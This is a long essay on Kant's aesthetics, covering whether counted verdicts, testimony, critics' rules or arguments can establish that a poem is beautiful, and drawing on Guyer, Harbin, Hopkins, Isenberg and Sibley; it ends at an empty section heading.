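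Guyer's critics mostly object that a prediction, even about ideal circumstances, is not a demand. A chemist who predicts that pure water will boil at 100 degrees does not think that the water ought to. Kenneth Rogerson therefore proposes that the demand is moral: people ought to appreciate the poem's beauty. On his account, if most people fail to, that is not evidence about the woman's verdict, just as widespread lying is not evidence that lying is permissible.

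Kant gives this proposal some support. He compares the expectation of agreement to a duty in §40, and he says in §59 that the beautiful claims everyone's assent only as a symbol of the morally good (5:353). Harbin answers with Kant's example of a symbol. A hand mill can symbolise a despotic state because both grind down whatever is put into them, though they look nothing alike (5:352). Similarly, taste and morality both require people to set private concerns aside, but it doesn't follow that taste gets its authority from morality. Harbin adds that if people needed a moral outlook before they could recognise beauty's claim on them, beauty could not help to prepare them for morality, as Kant thinks it does.

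A simpler difficulty is that nobody can feel pleasure on command, so a reader who has studied the poem and felt nothing has not obviously done anything wrong. Harbin quotes Kant's remark that an obligation to enjoyment is "a patent absurdity" (5:209n), but Kant is talking about a life spent pursuing the agreeable, so the remark doesn't settle whether we can be obliged to take pleasure in beauty.

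A moral demand is more plausible if it concerns attention, because people can decide whether to look. Kalar separates two demands, a moral one to attend to the beautiful object and a non-moral one to take pleasure in it. Richard Moran and Katalin Makkai also find in Kant at least a hint that others ought to seek the object out, not merely enjoy it if they come across it. Moran illustrates the idea with the narrator of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, who makes a vow to some hawthorns. If they are right, many people may fail the woman's poem by never opening the book, and no survey of its readers could record that failure.

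Ginsborg and Allison take the "should" to be a genuine norm but not a moral one. Harbin reports Allison's view that norms come from the conditions under which a mental power works successfully. On this view, someone who fails to respond to a beautiful thing is not using the power of judgment well, just as someone who contradicts herself is not reasoning well. Ginsborg appeals to "primitive" normativity, a sense, prior to any rule, that one's response to a thing is appropriate. For example, a small child who puts a third leaf beside two others may feel that it belongs there before she has the concept *leaf*. Ginsborg thinks that people could not acquire concepts without this sense, and that the woman has this sense about her response to the poem.

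Harbin argues against Allison that a person could ignore beauty all her life and still judge coherently about everything else. She argues against Ginsborg that someone who always let private interests influence their judgments of taste would have no trouble learning what a leaf is. Both objections show that taste is less essential to thinking than logic is, but a norm might apply to judgments of beauty without being essential to all thought.

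On either version of the norm, the majority could be wrong together, as a whole class can make the same mistake in long division. A teacher can work through the division and show the class where they went wrong, but nobody can do this for a poem. Disagreement between the woman and the majority therefore doesn't show that she, or any one of them, is wrong. The norm may explain what she means by "should", but nobody can use it to find out who has judged as they should.

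### Whether the demand is normative at all

Harbin concludes that Kant's demand is not normative. For her, a norm has to be something people can decide to follow or ignore. She thinks that when Kant writes of demands and rebukes in §7, he is describing how people talk, as he is when he says they speak as if beauty were a property of things. The woman can expect agreement simply because nothing private has produced her pleasure, so nothing restricts it to people like her. If most readers disagree, she can look for an interest or a psychological quirk that interfered with their judgment or hers. She cannot accuse them of breaking a rule, because nobody can say what the rule is.

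Dunn (2021), in *Kant and the Demands of Normativity*, replies that this requirement is too strict. He argues from the structure of Kant's philosophy. The understanding has its basic concepts and reason has the moral law, and each supplies the standard for its own kind of judgment. In the third *Critique*, Kant gives the power of judgment its own principle, purposiveness, which Dunn takes to govern feeling. Dunn thinks a judgment is normative if people can be held to account for it in light of a principle, even one that nobody can put into words. In matters of taste, that principle is common sense, which Kant calls an "indeterminate norm" (5:239).

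Harbin (2021), in *The Lawless Demand of Judgements of Taste*, answers that purposiveness does not govern the power of judgment as a whole. Scientists rely on purposiveness when they assume that nature forms an orderly system and look for its laws. With a beautiful thing, the search for a rule fails, and the pleasure arises from the free play that follows. She also argues that we cannot hold people responsible for meeting a standard when they cannot understand what would count as meeting it. Harbin bases the expectation of agreement on the pleasure's being disinterested, and she corrects Dunn, who had taken her to mean that the woman's feeling is so strong that it is as if the woman required agreement.

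Kant's text supports Dunn on the main point. In §22 he says that common sense is supposed to "justify judgments that contain a 'should'" (5:239). Here he is saying what a philosopher has to justify, not reporting how people talk. Harbin's basis for the expectation also has the weakness of Kant's argument in §6, since a disinterested pleasure may still be peculiar to one person. But she is right that calling the demand normative gives people little to act on. Dunn and Harbin could both tell a reader that pride or haste had spoiled his judgment, but neither could prove that he should have enjoyed the poem. They disagree largely about how much a standard must do to count as a norm.

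Jessica Williams offers a gentler account in *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste*. Nick Riggle had classed Kant as an individualist, meaning someone who treats an aesthetic claim as a verdict or a demand for agreement. Williams argues that people in an aesthetic community offer judgments of taste as invitations to work towards shared appreciation. On her account, most readers have declined the woman's invitation, which neither refutes her judgment nor puts them in the wrong. Williams's account fits the word "solicits" in §19 but not the rebukes in §7. In *The Demands of Beauty*, she notes how often Kant uses such strong language.

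### A common sense to have or to acquire

Kant thinks the "should", whatever its kind, presupposes a common sense. At the end of §22 he asks whether people actually have one. If common sense is "constitutive", experience would be impossible without it, and taste is "an original and natural faculty". If it is "regulative", it is a goal that reason sets for people who have yet to produce a common sense in themselves, and the "should" signifies only that they can come to agree. Kant says he "would not and cannot yet investigate" the matter (5:240).

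If everyone already has a common sense, a lasting split among careful readers is puzzling, because some of them must be misjudging without any sign of it. If common sense is still a goal, we should expect such splits, and a vote on a poem mainly measures how far a group has come towards a shared way of feeling.

It is odd that Kant leaves this open, since he has just argued in §21 that we have good reason to assume a common sense. Allison and the Kant scholar Samantha Matherne resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of common sense, one that knowledge requires and another that taste requires. Kant could then have established the first in §21 and still have doubts about the second in §22. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Makkai and Janum Sethi reject the distinction. Kant gives no sign of changing the subject between the two sections, but without some such distinction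 he seems to argue for a conclusion and then treat it as an open question a page later.

In *Kant on Aesthetic Autonomy and Common Sense* (2019), Matherne argues that we acquire the aesthetic kind of common sense through education. She uses this to explain the autonomy of taste, Kant's requirement that a judgment of taste rest on one's own response and not on other people's verdicts. Commentators usually describe autonomy as a ban on relying on testimony. Matherne points out that for Kant it also means determining one's own judgment and giving oneself the law, and she thinks people need a trained common sense to do this. In *Aesthetic Autonomy and Norms of Exposure* (2021), she adds that people need exposure to works of art to evaluate them autonomously. Someone who has read only three poems has had little practice in judging poetry, even if they can say which one they liked best.

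On Matherne's account, people can achieve autonomy by degrees, which is more realistic than supposing that everyone is born with it. But this also makes it harder to learn from agreement. A school can produce agreement by drilling all its pupils in the same twenty poems, and their shared verdicts would then be evidence about the syllabus. Kant would say that the pupils have not acquired taste unless each can judge the models for themselves (§17, 5:232).

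### Kant's case against counting verdicts

In §31, Kant says that the universal validity of a judgment of taste rests on the autonomy of the person who judges, not on collecting votes and asking other people what they feel (5:281). He seems to have thought differently when he was younger. Williams (2025), in *Robert Clewis on Kant and Aesthetic Normativity*, reports Clewis's view that the early Kant drew rules of taste partly from consensus about great works of art. On this approach, sharing the experience of beauty with others was a source of both pleasure and authority.

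Kant illustrates his mature position in §32 with a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise. He may give in because he wants to be admired, but he still regards their view as a common error. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he gives up his earlier opinion of his own accord (5:282). Kant thinks we revise our judgments in matters of reason the same way. If the poet had changed his mind simply because others disagreed, his judgment would have been "heteronomous", meaning that someone else's verdict had determined it.

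The example is less clear than Kant suggests. The older poet thinks he now agrees with the public because practice has improved his judgment, but he might also have absorbed the public's taste without noticing. Either way he would feel that he had changed his mind freely, and Kant gives him no way to tell which happened.

In §33 Kant describes a person who does not find a building, a view or a poem beautiful, although a hundred people praise it. He may pretend to like it to avoid seeming to lack taste. He may even begin to wonder whether he has seen enough things of that kind to have formed his taste properly. But he sees clearly that other people's approval does not prove the thing beautiful (5:284). Kant holds that critics' rules cannot prove it either.

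The pretence matters to anyone who counts verdicts, because the young poet and the man who fears for his reputation both say one thing in public and feel another. In a vote, they might have given the answers they thought others wanted to hear, with the poet voting against his own poem and the other man voting for a building that gave him no pleasure.

Honest votes would not satisfy Kant either. They could at most show the kind of agreement a host achieves when he pleases all his guests. Kant calls this agreement only "general" (*generale*), whereas a person who calls something beautiful claims "universal" (*universale*) agreement (§7, 5:213). The next guest may dislike everything on the table. A host who had pleased ten thousand guests instead of ten would have better evidence about what most people like, but still no grounds for saying that the dissatisfied guest ought to have liked the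 food.

### What Kant concedes

Kant does allow other people's verdicts several uses, one of which is to raise doubts. In §33 he compares a man whom a hundred people contradict to someone who thinks he sees a wood in the distance, but begins to doubt his own eyes because everyone else sees a town. Unfavourable verdicts can rightly make us suspicious of our own judgment of beauty in the same way, though Kant insists that they can never convince us that it is wrong (5:284).

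Kant can answer the objection that if dissent gives me a reason to doubt my verdict, more dissent should give me more reason, and enough of it should settle the matter. He can reply that dissent gives me a reason to check. Suppose a man loves a poem that his sister read at his wedding, and he finds that nobody else thinks much of it. Their indifference may prompt him to notice that he has been enjoying the memory. His discovery about his own pleasure, rather than their indifference, then corrects his judgment. If he looks for such a cause and finds none, he may keep his verdict, although he can't be certain that he hasn't missed something.

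Kant makes a second concession in §17, where he says that agreement among all times and peoples about certain objects, as far as it exists, is an empirical sign that taste comes from a ground "deeply buried in all human beings". He immediately calls this sign "weak and hardly sufficient for conjecture" (5:231–232). The agreement is supposed to indicate that taste has a common source, not that a particular poem is beautiful. Kant does not explain why the sign is weak, but one reason may be that people often like the same agreeable things too, so widespread liking for something doesn't show that people find it beautiful.

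Other people's verdicts also help to educate taste. Kant says that taste needs examples more than any other talent does, because no rule can teach it, and he recommends the works that people have esteemed the longest (§32, 5:283). He prefers literary models in dead languages, because their words no longer become dated and their grammar no longer changes with fashion (5:232n). Kant denies that relying on models makes taste a matter of copying, since we also treat the ancient mathematicians as models and nobody concludes that reason only imitates. He thinks a student should "follow" great authors by drawing on the same sources they did, rather than imitate them. On this view, the esteem of past readers is a good guide to what to read, but readers still have to judge the works for themselves.

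Finally, Kant recommends in §40 that people compare their judgment with the possible judgments of others, rather than the actual ones, by putting themselves in everyone else's position and setting aside the limitations that happen to affect their own judging (5:294). He calls this a "broad-minded way of thinking" (5:295). The wedding guest does it when he asks how the poem would strike someone who had not been there. A survey cannot replace this exercise, because respondents have limitations too, and adding up their answers does not remove the limitations that most of them share. But actual verdicts can help a person imagine the possible ones, particularly when they come from people whose circumstances are very different from their own.

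### Why witnesses can settle that it is a town

Kant contrasts beauty with matters of fact, where what many people have seen can be sufficient proof for someone who thinks he saw otherwise (§33, 5:284). A man who thinks he sees a wood should accept that it is a town if many others see a town. It is not obvious why he may keep his own judgment of a poem when many others disagree. Hopkins (2000), in *Beauty and Testimony*, finds a tension in Kant's theory. If a woman who enjoys a poem is entitled to demand that everyone agree with her, why can't someone who has not read it agree on her word?

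Hopkins argues that the role of pleasure in judgments of taste does not explain why we cannot learn from others that a poem is beautiful. Such a judgment rests on one's own pleasure, which hearing about the poem does not provide. But judgments of colour also rest on a response, namely how a thing looks, and people learn the colours of things from others all the time. Somebody has to have seen the thing, but not necessarily the person making the judgment. Saying that beauty requires one's own response only restates the puzzle, because it does not explain why beauty differs from colour in this way.

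Hopkins rejects several other answers. One is that there is no knowledge of beauty to pass on, but Kant thinks the woman's pleasure gives her grounds for her judgment, and the question is why she can't share them. Another is that I can never be sure her pleasure is disinterested. But I am not much better placed to know this about my own pleasure, and if she has examined hers carefully, she can tell me. A more promising answer is that anyone who says "that's beautiful" implies that they have seen the thing for themselves, so repeating someone else's verdict would be misleading. Hopkins suspects that this is largely true, but it explains only why I should not *say* that an unread poem is beautiful, not why I should not *believe* it.

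Hopkins thinks that testimony about beauty has some worth. If a friend whose taste he has come to trust on many mountain walks tells him that the Picos de Europa are beautiful, he can reasonably plan a holiday there. But her word gives him much weaker grounds for belief than it would about the colour of a flag. Verdicts on beauty also do not reinforce one another as other reports do. Several witnesses to a crime may each be unsure that the attacker wore a red top, and a detective who interviews them all can be surer of it than any of them. But if several people are each unsure whether a Romantic painting is beautiful, someone who has only heard their opinions is no better placed to judge than they are.

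Hopkins explains the difference with two accounts of testimony. On the first, which he traces to Hume, I infer that a report is true because similar reports have proved true. On the second, which he takes from Tyler Burge, I may simply believe what I am told unless I have reason for suspicion, and I then inherit whatever grounds the speaker had. He thinks the second account fits most testimony, such as a stranger's directions to a hotel, but only the first applies to beauty. The hearer therefore has to rely on the speaker's record, and usually has much weaker grounds than the speaker.

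This describes the difference well, but a speaker's record raises a further problem in matters of beauty. The friend has a good record because Hopkins has enjoyed the mountains she recommended. Her record shows that their tastes coincide, which is good reason to expect that he will enjoy the next range, but it does not show that either of them has good taste. Two people who both love sugar can advise each other just as reliably.

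If a hundred walkers look at the distant shape, each can correctly tell a town from a wood 60 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, then their reports can be very strong evidence. When a town and a wood are equally likely at the start, and ninety walkers report a town while ten report a wood, the odds in favour of a town are 1.5 to the power of 80, or over a hundred trillion to one. This result depends on the figure of 60 per cent, which one can establish by walking up to such shapes and counting the mistakes. One can check readers' verdicts on poems only against more verdicts, their own or other people's, and readers who grew up with the same books are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

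This is not Kant's explanation, and it leaves open whether the poem's beauty is a fact we cannot check or not a fact at all. Kant's emphasis on autonomy suggests another answer, which does not depend on reliability. Gorodeisky and Marcus, in *Aesthetic Rationality*, treat an aesthetic judgment as a way of appreciating a thing rather than a belief about it. Someone else can convince me that a joke is funny, but they cannot be amused on my behalf. Similarly, a hundred voices might give me good grounds to believe that a poem is beautiful, but I would still not have made a judgment of taste.

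This fits one detail of §33, where Kant says that what has pleased others can serve as the ground of a theoretical judgment but not of an *aesthetic* one. Hopkins takes him to deny that other people's opinions give us decent grounds for any view about a thing's beauty. On the narrower interpretation, Kant denies only that those opinions can take the place of the feeling. This claim is easier to defend but less surprising, and people who collect verdicts could accept it without giving anything up.

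The philosopher Jon Robson goes further in defending testimony. He argues that people can form perfectly good beliefs about beauty on the word of others, and that the oddness lies in asserting them without having seen or heard the work. Ordinary behaviour partly supports him, since people choose films, concerts and holidays on recommendation and do not regard themselves as guessing. But someone who buys a concert ticket may believe only that they will probably enjoy the evening, and Kant never denied that votes are good evidence of that.

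### Ninety readers out of a hundred

Suppose a hundred people read a poem, each without hearing what the others think, and ninety of them call it beautiful. A publisher can infer that most readers of the same sort will probably like it. Kant's host has this kind of knowledge about his guests. The publisher cannot yet tell whether the ninety found the poem beautiful or merely agreeable, because they would have used the same word if the poem had flattered their nationality or reminded them of home.

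If Guyer is right that each of the ninety is predicting what everyone would feel in ideal circumstances, their agreement is weak evidence if they are friends of the poet, and much stronger evidence if they are attentive strangers who know the language well. The boredom of the other ten is evidence against the prediction if they read the poem closely and had nothing at stake, but not if they only skimmed it. Another nine hundred admirers would not cancel that evidence, because the prediction is about everyone.

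On Rogerson's moral reading, the result has no bearing on what people ought to do. One might blame some of the ten for not giving the poem a chance, but it would be harsh to blame a reader who tried and felt nothing. If Ginsborg or Allison is right, ninety people have claimed that everyone should share their response, and ten have refused. The ninety are not correct just because there are more of them, and the ten may be the only ones who have judged as they should. That is hard to believe about most poems, but easier to believe about a fashionable, sentimental one.

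Harbin would check both groups for interfering conditions. If none of the ninety has a private reason for liking the poem, each of them may expect agreement, and Harbin would wonder whether the ten were paying attention. For Williams, the ninety can now invite the other ten to reread the poem with them. If common sense is something people still have to acquire, the result shows that these hundred readers have come to feel largely alike about this sort of poem, perhaps because they went to similar schools.

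If ninety out of a hundred readers call a poem beautiful, another reader who has seen only that result has a good reason to read the poem. If she dislikes it, she has a reason to reread it and ask whether she was in a bad mood or has read too few poems of this kind. Robson would also let her believe in the meantime that it is beautiful, and Hopkins would allow her a weak reason for thinking so. Kant would let her report that ninety readers called it beautiful, but he would not let her call it beautiful herself if it still gave her no pleasure after several careful readings.

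## Why no rule can prove beauty, and what critics' reasons do

A hundred favourable verdicts cannot make someone find a poem beautiful, and in §33 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant says that a good argument is even less able to do so. He imagines disliking a poem that someone reads to him or a play that someone takes him to. His companion cites Charles Batteux, a French theorist of the fine arts, or the German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, and shows that the work follows their rules. Even the passages Kant dislikes may follow them. Kant replies that he will stop his ears. He would rather believe that the rules are false, or that they do not apply here, than let a proof decide his judgment (5:284–285).

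### The play that follows every rule

The companion's argument has the form of a syllogism:

1. Every play that follows these rules is beautiful.
2. This play follows them.
3. Therefore this play is beautiful.

In §34 Kant calls a premise like the first one an objective "principle of taste", which would let us bring a thing under a concept and infer that it is beautiful. He thinks no such principle is possible, because I have to feel the pleasure directly in perceiving the thing, and "I cannot be talked into it" by proofs (5:285). He compares this to judging a dish. Someone may list its ingredients, remind me that I like every one, and add that it is healthy, but I still have to taste it (5:285). Judgments of taste are unusual in this way because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kant had defined judgment in the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the capacity to bring things under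 rules.

Kant's reason supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. If a judgment of taste has to rest on one's own pleasure, and no proof can produce that pleasure, then no proof can lead anyone to a judgment of taste. But the general principle that such a proof would start from could still be true. A baker can infer from a recipe that a cake will be sweet before anybody tastes it. Someone who knew enough about plays and audiences might similarly discover that every play of a certain kind pleases everyone who watches it attentively and impartially. They would then know a true principle about beautiful plays, but would still have to see a particular play to judge it for themselves.

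Kant allows for such regularities. He says in §34 that critics apply "empirical rules" of psychology, which describe how taste actually works (5:286), but he denies that these rules have authority over the person judging. We trust a measurement over our eyes about whether a table top is square, but if a play follows the rules and bores an attentive spectator, Kant distrusts the rules. This is reasonable if critics arrived at the rules by observing which plays pleased people, since the spectator's boredom is then new evidence against the rules.

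Still, stopping one's ears is excessive. The spectator may have been tired or missed a turn in the plot, so a rule that has held for a hundred plays gives him a reason to see this one again. Kant says a page later that critics' reasoning can help correct and broaden our judgments of taste (5:286).

### Tulips in general

Kant allows general statements about beautiful things. The understanding can compare many people's verdicts and conclude that all tulips are beautiful (§33, 5:285). This conclusion is an aesthetically grounded logical judgment, like the earlier statement about roses in general. It applies a predicate to everything under a concept, so it is true or false in the ordinary way, but it is not a judgment of taste.

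Suppose a florist believes that all tulips are beautiful and infers that an unopened crate of tulips contains beautiful flowers. Her inference is valid and gives her a good reason to buy the crate, but she has not yet made a judgment of taste about any flower in it. If she opens the crate and doesn't find one of the tulips beautiful, she may look again in better light. If her response doesn't change, she can't use the generalisation to overrule it, because the generalisation only summarises responses like hers. That tulip counts against the claim that *all* tulips are beautiful, though a few dull roses would not refute the claim that roses *in general* are beautiful.

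This is a problem for Kant. If all tulips are beautiful, being a tulip is enough to make a thing beautiful, and he seems to have accepted the kind of principle he calls impossible in the next section. His best answer is that people can know the generalisation only through single judgments, and can use it only to predict further ones. That protects the autonomy of taste, but he must then concede that beauty may have reliable signs, which a person who has never enjoyed a tulip could learn.

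### Arguing without proof

If nobody can prove that a thing is beautiful, why do people argue about it? Kant begins §56 with two sayings, that everyone has their own taste and that there is no disputing about taste. He says people without taste use the first to defend themselves against criticism. He thinks most people also accept that we can *argue* about taste even if we cannot *dispute* about it, though this third proposition has never become a proverb (5:338).

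Both activities aim at agreement. People who dispute try to reach it by proofs from determinate concepts, as when two carpenters disagree about whether a table top is square and one of them fetches a ruler. People who argue (*streiten*, which other translators render as "quarrel") also hope to agree, but they have no ruler. Their hope makes sense only if their judgments have grounds that are more than private, and this contradicts the first saying. Kant sets out the conflict as an antinomy, his term for a pair of principles that seem to contradict each other although each seems well founded (5:338–339):

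- **Thesis:** A judgment of taste does not rest on concepts, because otherwise people could settle their disagreements about it by proofs.
- **Antithesis:** A judgment of taste does rest on concepts, because otherwise people could not even argue about it, or claim that others must agree.

Kant's solution in §57 is that "concept" means something different in the thesis and the antithesis. The thesis is true because a judgment of taste does not rest on a *determinate* concept, and the antithesis is true because it does rest on an *indeterminate* one (5:340–341). He identifies the indeterminate concept as that of the supersensible. Kant holds that we perceive things only as they appear to us, and that what underlies these appearances is beyond the senses. We can form an idea of it but can know nothing about it. He suggests that a judgment of taste holds for everyone because its ground may lie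 in the "supersensible substratum of humanity" (5:340), which we would all share. Since this concept gives us no knowledge of any object, nobody can use it to prove that an object is beautiful.

Many readers find Kant's appeal to the supersensible obscure, with good reason. The supersensible is meant to underlie every object, including both a tulip and a blocked drain, so it cannot explain why we should agree that only the tulip is beautiful. It also cannot help two people settle a disagreement about the tulip, because neither can point to anything in the tulip that bears on the supersensible. Kant admits that he can only indicate this idea as the "sole key" to taste and that nothing can make taste more comprehensible (5:341).

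Kant accepts the idea because he sees only two alternatives to it. One is that a judgment of taste is correct only insofar as many people happen to agree with it, which they do because they happen to be built alike. The other is that people who find a thing beautiful are really perceiving its perfection in a confused way (5:345–346). Kant believes he has refuted both, but his own account of free play offers a third. Free play gives no rule for picking out beautiful things, but people could share it. It would make the thesis and the antithesis compatible without any claim about what lies beyond the senses. Kant comes close to this when he describes the concept as that of a general ground for nature's suitability to our power of judgment (5:340).

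Without the supersensible, the solution shows only that people can consistently deny that beauty is provable and still argue about it. Kant doesn't ask more of it, since he says that resolving an antinomy means showing that two apparently conflicting statements are compatible (5:340). Whether people really have shared grounds depends on the Deduction, where Kant fails to show that the same object produces free play in everyone. The distinction between arguing and disputing is still valuable, because people do argue about poems without expecting a proof, and a theory of taste should explain what they are doing.

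### Churches, sonnets and average men

Rules play a part in judging some things, which Kant explains by distinguishing two kinds of beauty. We judge *free* beauty without any concept of what the thing should be. His examples in the *Analytic of the Beautiful* include flowers, hummingbirds, the foliage on wallpaper and music without words. Even a botanist, who knows that a flower is the plant's reproductive organ, ignores this when judging its beauty. We judge *adherent* beauty under a concept of the thing's purpose, as we do with a horse, a palace or an arsenal (§16, 5:229–230).

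Kant says that one could add many pleasing things to a building if only it were not supposed to be a church (5:230). A ceiling of coloured mirrors might delight people in a dance hall but be wrong for a church. People can therefore lay down rules for church ceilings. Kant calls these rules for combining taste with reason, or the beautiful with the good, and denies that they are rules of taste (5:230). They exclude the mirrors because of what a church is for, but they don't determine which of the suitable ceilings are beautiful.

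The distinction also helps resolve some disagreements. One visitor may admire the mirrors simply for their pattern of light, while another accuses him of bad taste because the building is a church. Kant says that both may be judging correctly, the first by what he has before his senses and the second by what he has in his thoughts (5:231). A third person can end their quarrel by pointing this out. This proves nothing about the ceiling, but it shows the two visitors that they were not contradicting each other.

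Poems are like churches in this respect, because Kant thinks that anyone judging a work of art as art must consider what it is supposed to be (§48, 5:311). He also holds that every art has a mechanical part that can be learned by rule (§47, 5:310). In poetry this includes correct language and metre (§43, 5:304). A teacher can therefore prove that a sonnet is a line short, and a rubric for sonnets can include that fault. But Kant says a poem may be "pretty and elegant" and still lack spirit (§49, 5:313). Such rules are better at finding faults than at establishing beauty, and even the faults are faults only in that kind of poem, since an ode can have fifteen lines though a sonnet can't.

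Kant's most precise example of a standard that falls short of beauty is an average. Someone who has seen a thousand grown men, he suggests, forms an image of a normal man as if the imagination had laid all thousand images on top of one another. One could get the same result by adding up the men's heights and widths and dividing by a thousand (§17, 5:234–235). The result varies by country. Kant calls this image the "normal idea" and treats conformity to it as a condition of beauty in a human figure, but says that it pleases only because it breaks no such condition. It is "merely academically correct", and a perfectly regular face usually expresses nothing (5:235 and note). Kant is averaging bodies, not people's verdicts on them, so the passage does not settle how much weight an average verdict deserves. It does show that he thought one could calculate a standard of correctness without finding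 what makes a particular face beautiful.

### Why a poet cannot supply the rule

In Kant's theory of genius, good poets are no more able than critics to state a rule for beautiful poems. Kant argues that all art presupposes rules, because otherwise its products would be accidents, but that no rule based on a concept can determine what is beautiful. The rule must therefore come from the artist's own nature, and he defines genius as the inborn talent through which "nature gives the rule to art" (§46, 5:307). A genius has to be original, but since nonsense can be original too, the works must also serve others as models. Geniuses cannot explain how their ideas came to them or tell others how to have similar ones (5:307–308).

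Kant says that Isaac Newton could set out every step from the elements of geometry to his great discoveries so that others could follow, whereas Homer could not show how his ideas arose and came together (§47, 5:308–309). The comparison is unfair because it sets Newton's finished proofs beside Homer's process of invention. Newton may have had no better idea than Homer of why a thought occurred to him. The real difference is that readers can check a finished proof step by step, but can't check a finished poem that way.

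So Kant says that other people must abstract the rule from the work itself (5:309). He quotes a line that shows how little such an abstraction achieves, from a description of a beautiful morning by J. P. L. Withof, whom he does not name: "The sun streamed forth, as tranquillity streams from virtue" (§49, 5:316). Poets more often use something visible to illustrate something abstract, but Withof uses virtue to illustrate the sunrise. Kant thinks that the idea of virtue brings many calming feelings and the prospect of a happy future, which no definite concept fully captures.

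A student might infer from the line that a poet should describe something that flows, compare it with a benefit that flows from a good quality, and use the same verb twice. But following that rule could also produce "The tap dripped on, as interest drips from thrift," which is a joke. We could add that the poet should choose something nobler than a tap, but the student would need taste to judge what is nobler. Kant instead expects young artists to learn from models by testing their own talent against them (5:309). He also expects them to revise, and says an artist finds a satisfying form only after many laborious attempts, comparing the work each time with their own taste (§48, 5:312).

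### What critics may do

Kant quotes Hume's remark that critics can reason more plausibly than cooks, and adds that critics face the same limit, since people must still taste for themselves (§34, 5:285–286). Critics cannot give a general formula for beauty, but they can use examples to show how a work brings imagination and understanding into agreement. Kant calls this the *art* of criticism. His own project is criticism as a *science*, which explains how our mental powers make judgments of taste possible (5:286).

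Kant's comments on Withof's line are criticism in the first sense. He describes what happens when a reader imagines being a virtuous person and then thinks of the sunrise. He does not claim that lines which mention virtue are beautiful. A reader who had taken the comparison for a pious cliché might try this and enjoy the line for the first time. If another reader tried it and still found the line preachy, Kant would have no further argument to offer. It is not obvious why we should call his comments reasons if a reader can accept everything in them and still reject the verdict.

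In *Critical Communication* (1949), the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg argued that, contrary to the usual view, critics don't rely on a general norm to connect their reasons to their verdicts. His main example is a critic's remark that the outline of the figures in an El Greco painting rises and falls like a wave. Anyone could quickly draw a hundred wavelike outlines with no artistic value, so the critic can't be praising the painting just for having one. The critic is directing viewers to one particular curve, and they learn exactly what the remark means only when they see it. According to Avcı (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, Isenberg thought that criticism aims in this way to bring people to share a feeling. Avcı argues that Isenberg's theory keeps both the feeling and the claim to validity that Kant found in judgments of taste.

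A critic can point to the verb in Withof's German line, *Die Sonne quoll hervor, wie Ruh' aus Tugend quillt*. *Quellen* describes water welling up from a spring, so the sun rises without effort rather than blazing or climbing. The verb returns as the last word, now for the calm of a good person, which also comes unforced. The repetition is no evidence that the line is beautiful, because the line about the tap repeats a verb too. Pointing it out may still be useful, because a reader who listens for the second verb may notice how quietly the thought ends.

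Isenberg's account explains why critics' reasons work best in front of the work, and why a summary of a review is a poor substitute for the review. But the account makes it harder to tell a reason from any other influence. A glass of wine or the critic's fame might also bring a reader to enjoy the line. Isenberg can reply that the remark about the verb helps the reader perceive something in the line, and the wine does not. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the remark can get two people to notice the same thing. They may both hear the verb return and still disagree about whether the repetition is lovely or contrived.

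### Delicate or merely pale

Isenberg also held that no purely descriptive statement about a work would make us say in advance that we will like the work better if the statement is true. The British philosopher Frank Sibley doubted this. Someone who loves the sea might well like any poem better for having a ship in it. But this concerns what people happen to like. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) asked instead whether a description can ever guarantee that a thing has an aesthetic quality such as grace or delicacy.

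Sibley divides remarks about works of art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make the first kind, such as that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters. The second kind, such as that the painting is serene or that the characters never come to life, requires taste, by which he means an ability to notice things rather than a set of likings. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. For example, a vase may be delicate because of its colours and curves. Yet Sibley claims that no set of non-aesthetic features is enough to establish, by a general rule, that an aesthetic term applies.

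Sibley compares "delicate" with "intelligent" and with the legal concept of a contract. There is no complete list of what makes people intelligent, but being good at chess can count only in favour, and we cannot deny that someone with enough such abilities is intelligent. Offer and acceptance create a contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it, so if we know that nothing of the kind is present, we know that there is a contract. Sibley thinks that "delicate" differs from both. A vase may be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, with nothing heavy or angular about it, and still be insipid rather than delicate. Pale colours and slight curves are as typical of anaemic things as of delicate ones.

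Some features do not even typically count for or against a work. Sibley observes that one poem is powerful because of its regular metre and rhyme, while another is monotonous because of them. Withof's line is a regular alexandrine, with six stresses and a pause in the middle, and its evenness suits the calm it describes, but four hundred such lines in a row might bore a reader. A critic who calls the line serene and mentions its metre, its repeated verb and its early-morning subject may be right about why this line is serene, even though another line could have all three and be flat.

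Sibley does allow that a description can rule out some aesthetic qualities. If a painting consists only of a few very pale blue and grey bars on a pale fawn ground, it can't be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later article that defends his main claim, calls his talk of "negative" conditions misleading. Sibley also admits some marginal exceptions to that claim. With certain glassware, the thinner it is, the more delicate it is, and a sufficiently gruesome description of a face may guarantee that the face is ugly.

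A description that specified every visible detail of a delicate vase could, in a sense, be sufficient to establish that a vase is delicate. A second vase that matched it would look exactly the same, so it would be odd to call only the first one delicate. Sibley can accept this, because he says that an aesthetic quality may depend on a unique combination of features and that the slightest change might make all the difference. But he denies that people could extract a rule from one vase and apply it with confidence to a different one. His examples make this convincing for the rules that critics actually propose. They show that nobody has stated a connection between features and qualities that would settle new cases, but not that no regular connection exists.

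Sibley imagines a man without sensitivity who studies which things people call delicate, works out some generalisations and often uses the word correctly. Sibley says the man "has not seen, but guessed", and a small change in an object could make his generalisations fail without warning. A trained scorer is in a similar position, except that researchers can make such changes and check the effect on its scores.

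Critics cannot prove that a work is serene, so Sibley describes how they try to get others to see it. They point out non-aesthetic features, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting. They name the quality or link it to those features. They use metaphors and comparisons, and ask how flat the picture would look if a certain yellow were lighter. They repeat themselves in different words, and they gesture. Sibley thinks we find this puzzling only because we expect criticism to work like a proof. Parents and teachers use the same methods to introduce children to words like "graceful", and the children do learn them. This explains how talking can change what people notice. But if the audience still doesn't see the quality, the critic can conclude either that the audience lacks sensitivity or that the quality isn't there, and Sibley gives no test for deciding which.

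### Features that always count in favour

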